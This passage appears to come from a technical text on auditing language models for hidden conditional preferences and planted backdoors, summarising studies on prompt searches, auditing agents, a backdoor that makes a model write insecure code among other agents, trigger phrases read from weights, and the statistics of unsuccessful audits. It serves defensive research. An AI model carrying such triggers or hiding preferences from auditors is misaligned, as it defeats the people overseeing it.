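A search that starts with single conditions works well if each condition holds in half of the grant cases, because the preference becomes clearer at each step. The rural applicant then ranks first in 58% of all cases, in 66% of those with one grant left, and in 82% of those that are also tied. But if the model favoured the town applicant just as strongly in ties with two grants left, the address would have no average effect, and nothing would lead the search to pick it out.

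Real logs give a weaker signal because near ties under scarcity are rare. In the mix of 10,000 decisions used earlier, the rural advantage among cases with one grant is no larger than one standard error. The auditor can use the log to find possible conditions, then write balanced cases to test them.

Some searches of logs start from signs that something went wrong. OpenAI uses AI judges to review conversations in which the user's mood worsens, and finds that these are about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave. The user's mood would be a poor guide to the rural preference, because a town applicant who loses a tie never sees the comparison and the officer who reads the ranking has no reason to be upset.

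#### Searching for prompts

In *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Transluce searched for single prompts that make six open models behave in unexpected ways. One method used the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a chosen behaviour, and the other generated and tested many prompts. The searches found more than 1,300 patterns, including one in which a model answered an English question in Russian. Some behaviours appeared in only 1% of responses to the prompts that produced them.

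A second model judged whether each response showed the behaviour, but because of gaps in the judge's instructions, the search also turned up responses that were wrongly counted. An early version of the judge counted "applying ice to skin" as a recommendation of self-harm. The researchers corrected the instructions over several rounds of human review.

Applying this approach to the grant model would require a different judge, one that compares two runs with the addresses swapped, because a single ranking with the rural applicant first looks reasonable. An evolving search would also work poorly against a perfect gate. Prompts that nearly meet the conditions score zero, so the scores don't show whether the search is getting closer. A masked preference is easier to find because swapping the addresses changes the logits in every case.

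Chowdhury and colleagues found prompts that trigger the behaviour but left it to later research to determine which parts of the prompts are responsible. In the grant example, the search would find a case in which the preference affects the decision, and the auditor could then change one condition at a time to see which ones trigger it. This can fail if either of two conditions is enough to trigger the preference, because removing one leaves the other in place.

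#### Auditing agents

Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI agent that also adapts its search, choosing each question after reading earlier answers. One behaviour planted in a model was scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expressed when discussing specific laws. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 15 with a tool that generated varied openings for the model's replies.

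Early evidence can also narrow a search too soon. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent reports from another auditing agent, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those investigations it used its questions to test ideas from the reports. The agent found a model that defers to users more often (in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17) but found one protective of animals less often (37, down from 60).

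*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model trained to write insecure code when it infers that it is working alongside other AI agents. A blind auditor received 36 unlabelled outputs, balanced across conditions. It named the multi-agent setting as the trigger in 9 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 runs on a clean model. When asked only whether a hidden policy existed, the auditor nearly always said yes, so that answer was of little use. The auditor could compare the two settings because the sample contained outputs from both. To allow the same kind of comparison for the grant model, a sample would need all four cells and both positions of the address. The experiment had only one altered model and one clean one, so its success rate may not carry over to others.

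An auditor can use limited-parameter fine-tuning, the method that Kane and colleagues developed, to find out whether a search is worthwhile. The training examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For the model that was sceptical of AI laws, examples of dismissing internal safety checks and urging rapid deployment were close enough. But the method does not show when the behaviour appears, and Kane and colleagues did not establish how often it misses behaviours or raises false alarms.

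None of these studies measured how well a search identifies two ordinary circumstances that matter only together. Each behaviour in the agent benchmark depends on at most one context, such as a topic or a type of user. The success rates therefore give little indication of how often an agent would find the rural preference.

### Discovering what drives a model's judgements

Some methods start from a large set of choices and look for what the preferred options have in common, so the auditor does not have to name an attribute first. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) collected 27,734 pairs of responses and asked three models to choose the better response in each. They converted each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then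 used a sparse autoencoder to break these differences into 32 features.

A language model described each feature from five strong examples. The researchers then tested each description on 100 other pairs, and 18 passed after a Bonferroni correction. One feature separated responses about concrete structures and measurable processes from those that embraced uncertainty. All three models favoured the concrete responses, while human raters tended to prefer the other kind.

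The features predicted the models' choices only modestly. Given one pair where GPT-5.1 chose the first response and one where it chose the second, the features ranked the two correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods trained directly on GPT-5.1's choices achieved 81%. Wedgwood and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the choices depend on the differences in a strongly nonlinear way, possibly including interactions. However, the better methods also received the prompt, which may explain some of their advantage.

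*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to seven datasets of human choices used to train models. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two responses, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. When used to predict which response people chose, the features it found achieved 67% of a fine-tuned language model's improvement over guessing. Such an analysis could reveal a preference in the training labels before a model learns it.

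The main analysis by Movva and colleagues gives each feature one coefficient, which assumes that the feature has the same effect on the log-odds in every case. They also examined one kind of interaction by letting coefficients vary between annotators. The typical annotator strongly disliked paragraphs in place of bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred them. Movva and colleagues did not test whether one feature changes the effect of another.

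Both methods would probably miss the conditions in the grant example. The number of grants is the same for both applicants, so it largely disappears when the auditor subtracts one file from the other. The number may not even appear in the files, and Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt did not improve their predictions. Closeness is harder still to find because it depends on how small the difference in merit is, regardless of which applicant is ahead.

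An auditor could add these conditions to the regression:

log-odds that the first file wins = d + z(β + β₁c + β₂t + β₃ct)

Here d is the merit gap, z is +1 if the first file has the rural address and −1 if the second does, c is 1 when one grant is left, and t is 1 at an exact tie and 0 at a wide gap. The masked version has β = 1.5 and zeros for the other coefficients, while the gated version has β₃ = 1.5 and zeros for the others. But to write this equation, the auditor must already suspect that scarcity and closeness matter. Discovery methods could suggest the address, but the auditor would still have to test it in combination with a list of circumstances.

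### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for a planted trigger without running the suspect model. The method requires the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, along with several clean fine-tuned versions of that original. For each layer it examines, it calculates ΔW, the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean version. It then measures the length of ΔW·x(k), where x(k) is the typical input to that layer for token k. A large value means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token.

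Those raw values mostly reflect the original model, as shown by their correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean versions. Khilar therefore converts each token's value into a z-score based on differences between clean versions, and ranks tokens by their highest z-score at any of the places examined. Comparisons between clean models go through the same step, so the threshold for detecting a backdoor accounts for the number of places searched.

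In one test, the model gave correct answers unless the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", which made it agree with the user's suggestion. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. In all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. But the models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the method finds a trace of the trigger in those weights but not the mechanism behind the backdoor.

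The method could recover at most part of the grant preference. It might rank "rural" highly if fine-tuning strengthened the model's response to that word, but no single token means "these two scores are almost equal". It also discards candidates that contain digits or have fewer than three letters, which rules out the scores. Khilar tested only fixed phrases.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, studied a trigger that is closer to a combination of ordinary circumstances. They trained small networks to decide whether a request for radiotherapy planning needed review by a physicist. In three networks, they planted an exception that let a request through if an anatomical structure was missing and the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Either condition could occur in an ordinary request, and the volume window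 covered only about 1% of the permitted range.

Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights and the written rules but could not run the networks. It found the exception in one of the three networks. It also identified the flaw in each of 15 other networks, in which training had hidden a rule or shifted a threshold. Those flaws were visible in single units and could also be found with simple statistics chosen for each type of flaw. Without being pressed for a verdict, Claude cleared only two of five healthy networks.

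These networks had between 433 and 4,801 parameters, far fewer than any language model has. Nusrat and Nusrat also report that comparing the networks' decisions with the written rules detected every flaw. An auditor of the grant model cannot check an individual tied decision this way because the rules do not determine a correct winner. The auditor can check only whether swapping the addresses changes the decision.

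### What an unsuccessful search can establish

No finite set of tests can prove that a model has no hidden preference, whether planted or learned by accident, because the model can match a neutral one on every tested prompt and differ on the next. Reading the weights does not always solve this problem. Khilar reviews proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who constructs certain kinds of network can hide a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect, even with access to all the weights. Those proofs assume an adversary who designs the weights, so they do not show that a preference learned by accident is equally hard to find.

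A random sample can still limit how often a stated effect occurs in a stated population. Suppose the effect occurs in a proportion p of cases. The chance that n independent random cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the auditor finds nothing in n cases, they can say with 95% confidence that the effect occurs in at most about 3/n of the population.

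For example, an auditor draws 500 decisions at random from last year's records and reruns each with the addresses swapped. The office always takes the answer with the higher logit, and no award changes. The auditor can conclude that the swap would have changed at most 0.6% of that year's awards. This does not rule out the rural preference, because scarce ties make up only 0.5% of decisions in the original mix, and a sample of 500 would contain none about 8% of the time. If the auditor reran 1,000 decisions and no award changed, the limit would fall to 0.3%. That is below the 0.5% of decisions that are scarce ties, so it would rule out a preference that decides every one of them.

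Sampling directly from a suspected cell gives a much tighter limit on the effect in that cell. If swapping the addresses changes nothing in 300 scarce ties, the effect occurs in at most 1% of scarce ties, or 0.005% of all decisions. This test does not cover other cells, so the auditor also needs the general sample.

The limit depends on how the auditor chose and tested the cases. A thousand prompts made from ten templates are not a thousand independent cases. An adaptive search does not sample prompts at random, so an unsuccessful one gives no such limit, however many prompts it tries. If the test detects only half of the affected cases, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit also applies only to the population the auditor sampled. If the budget shrinks and scarce ties become ten times as common, the auditor has to draw a new sample or recalculate the limit from separate samples of each cell.
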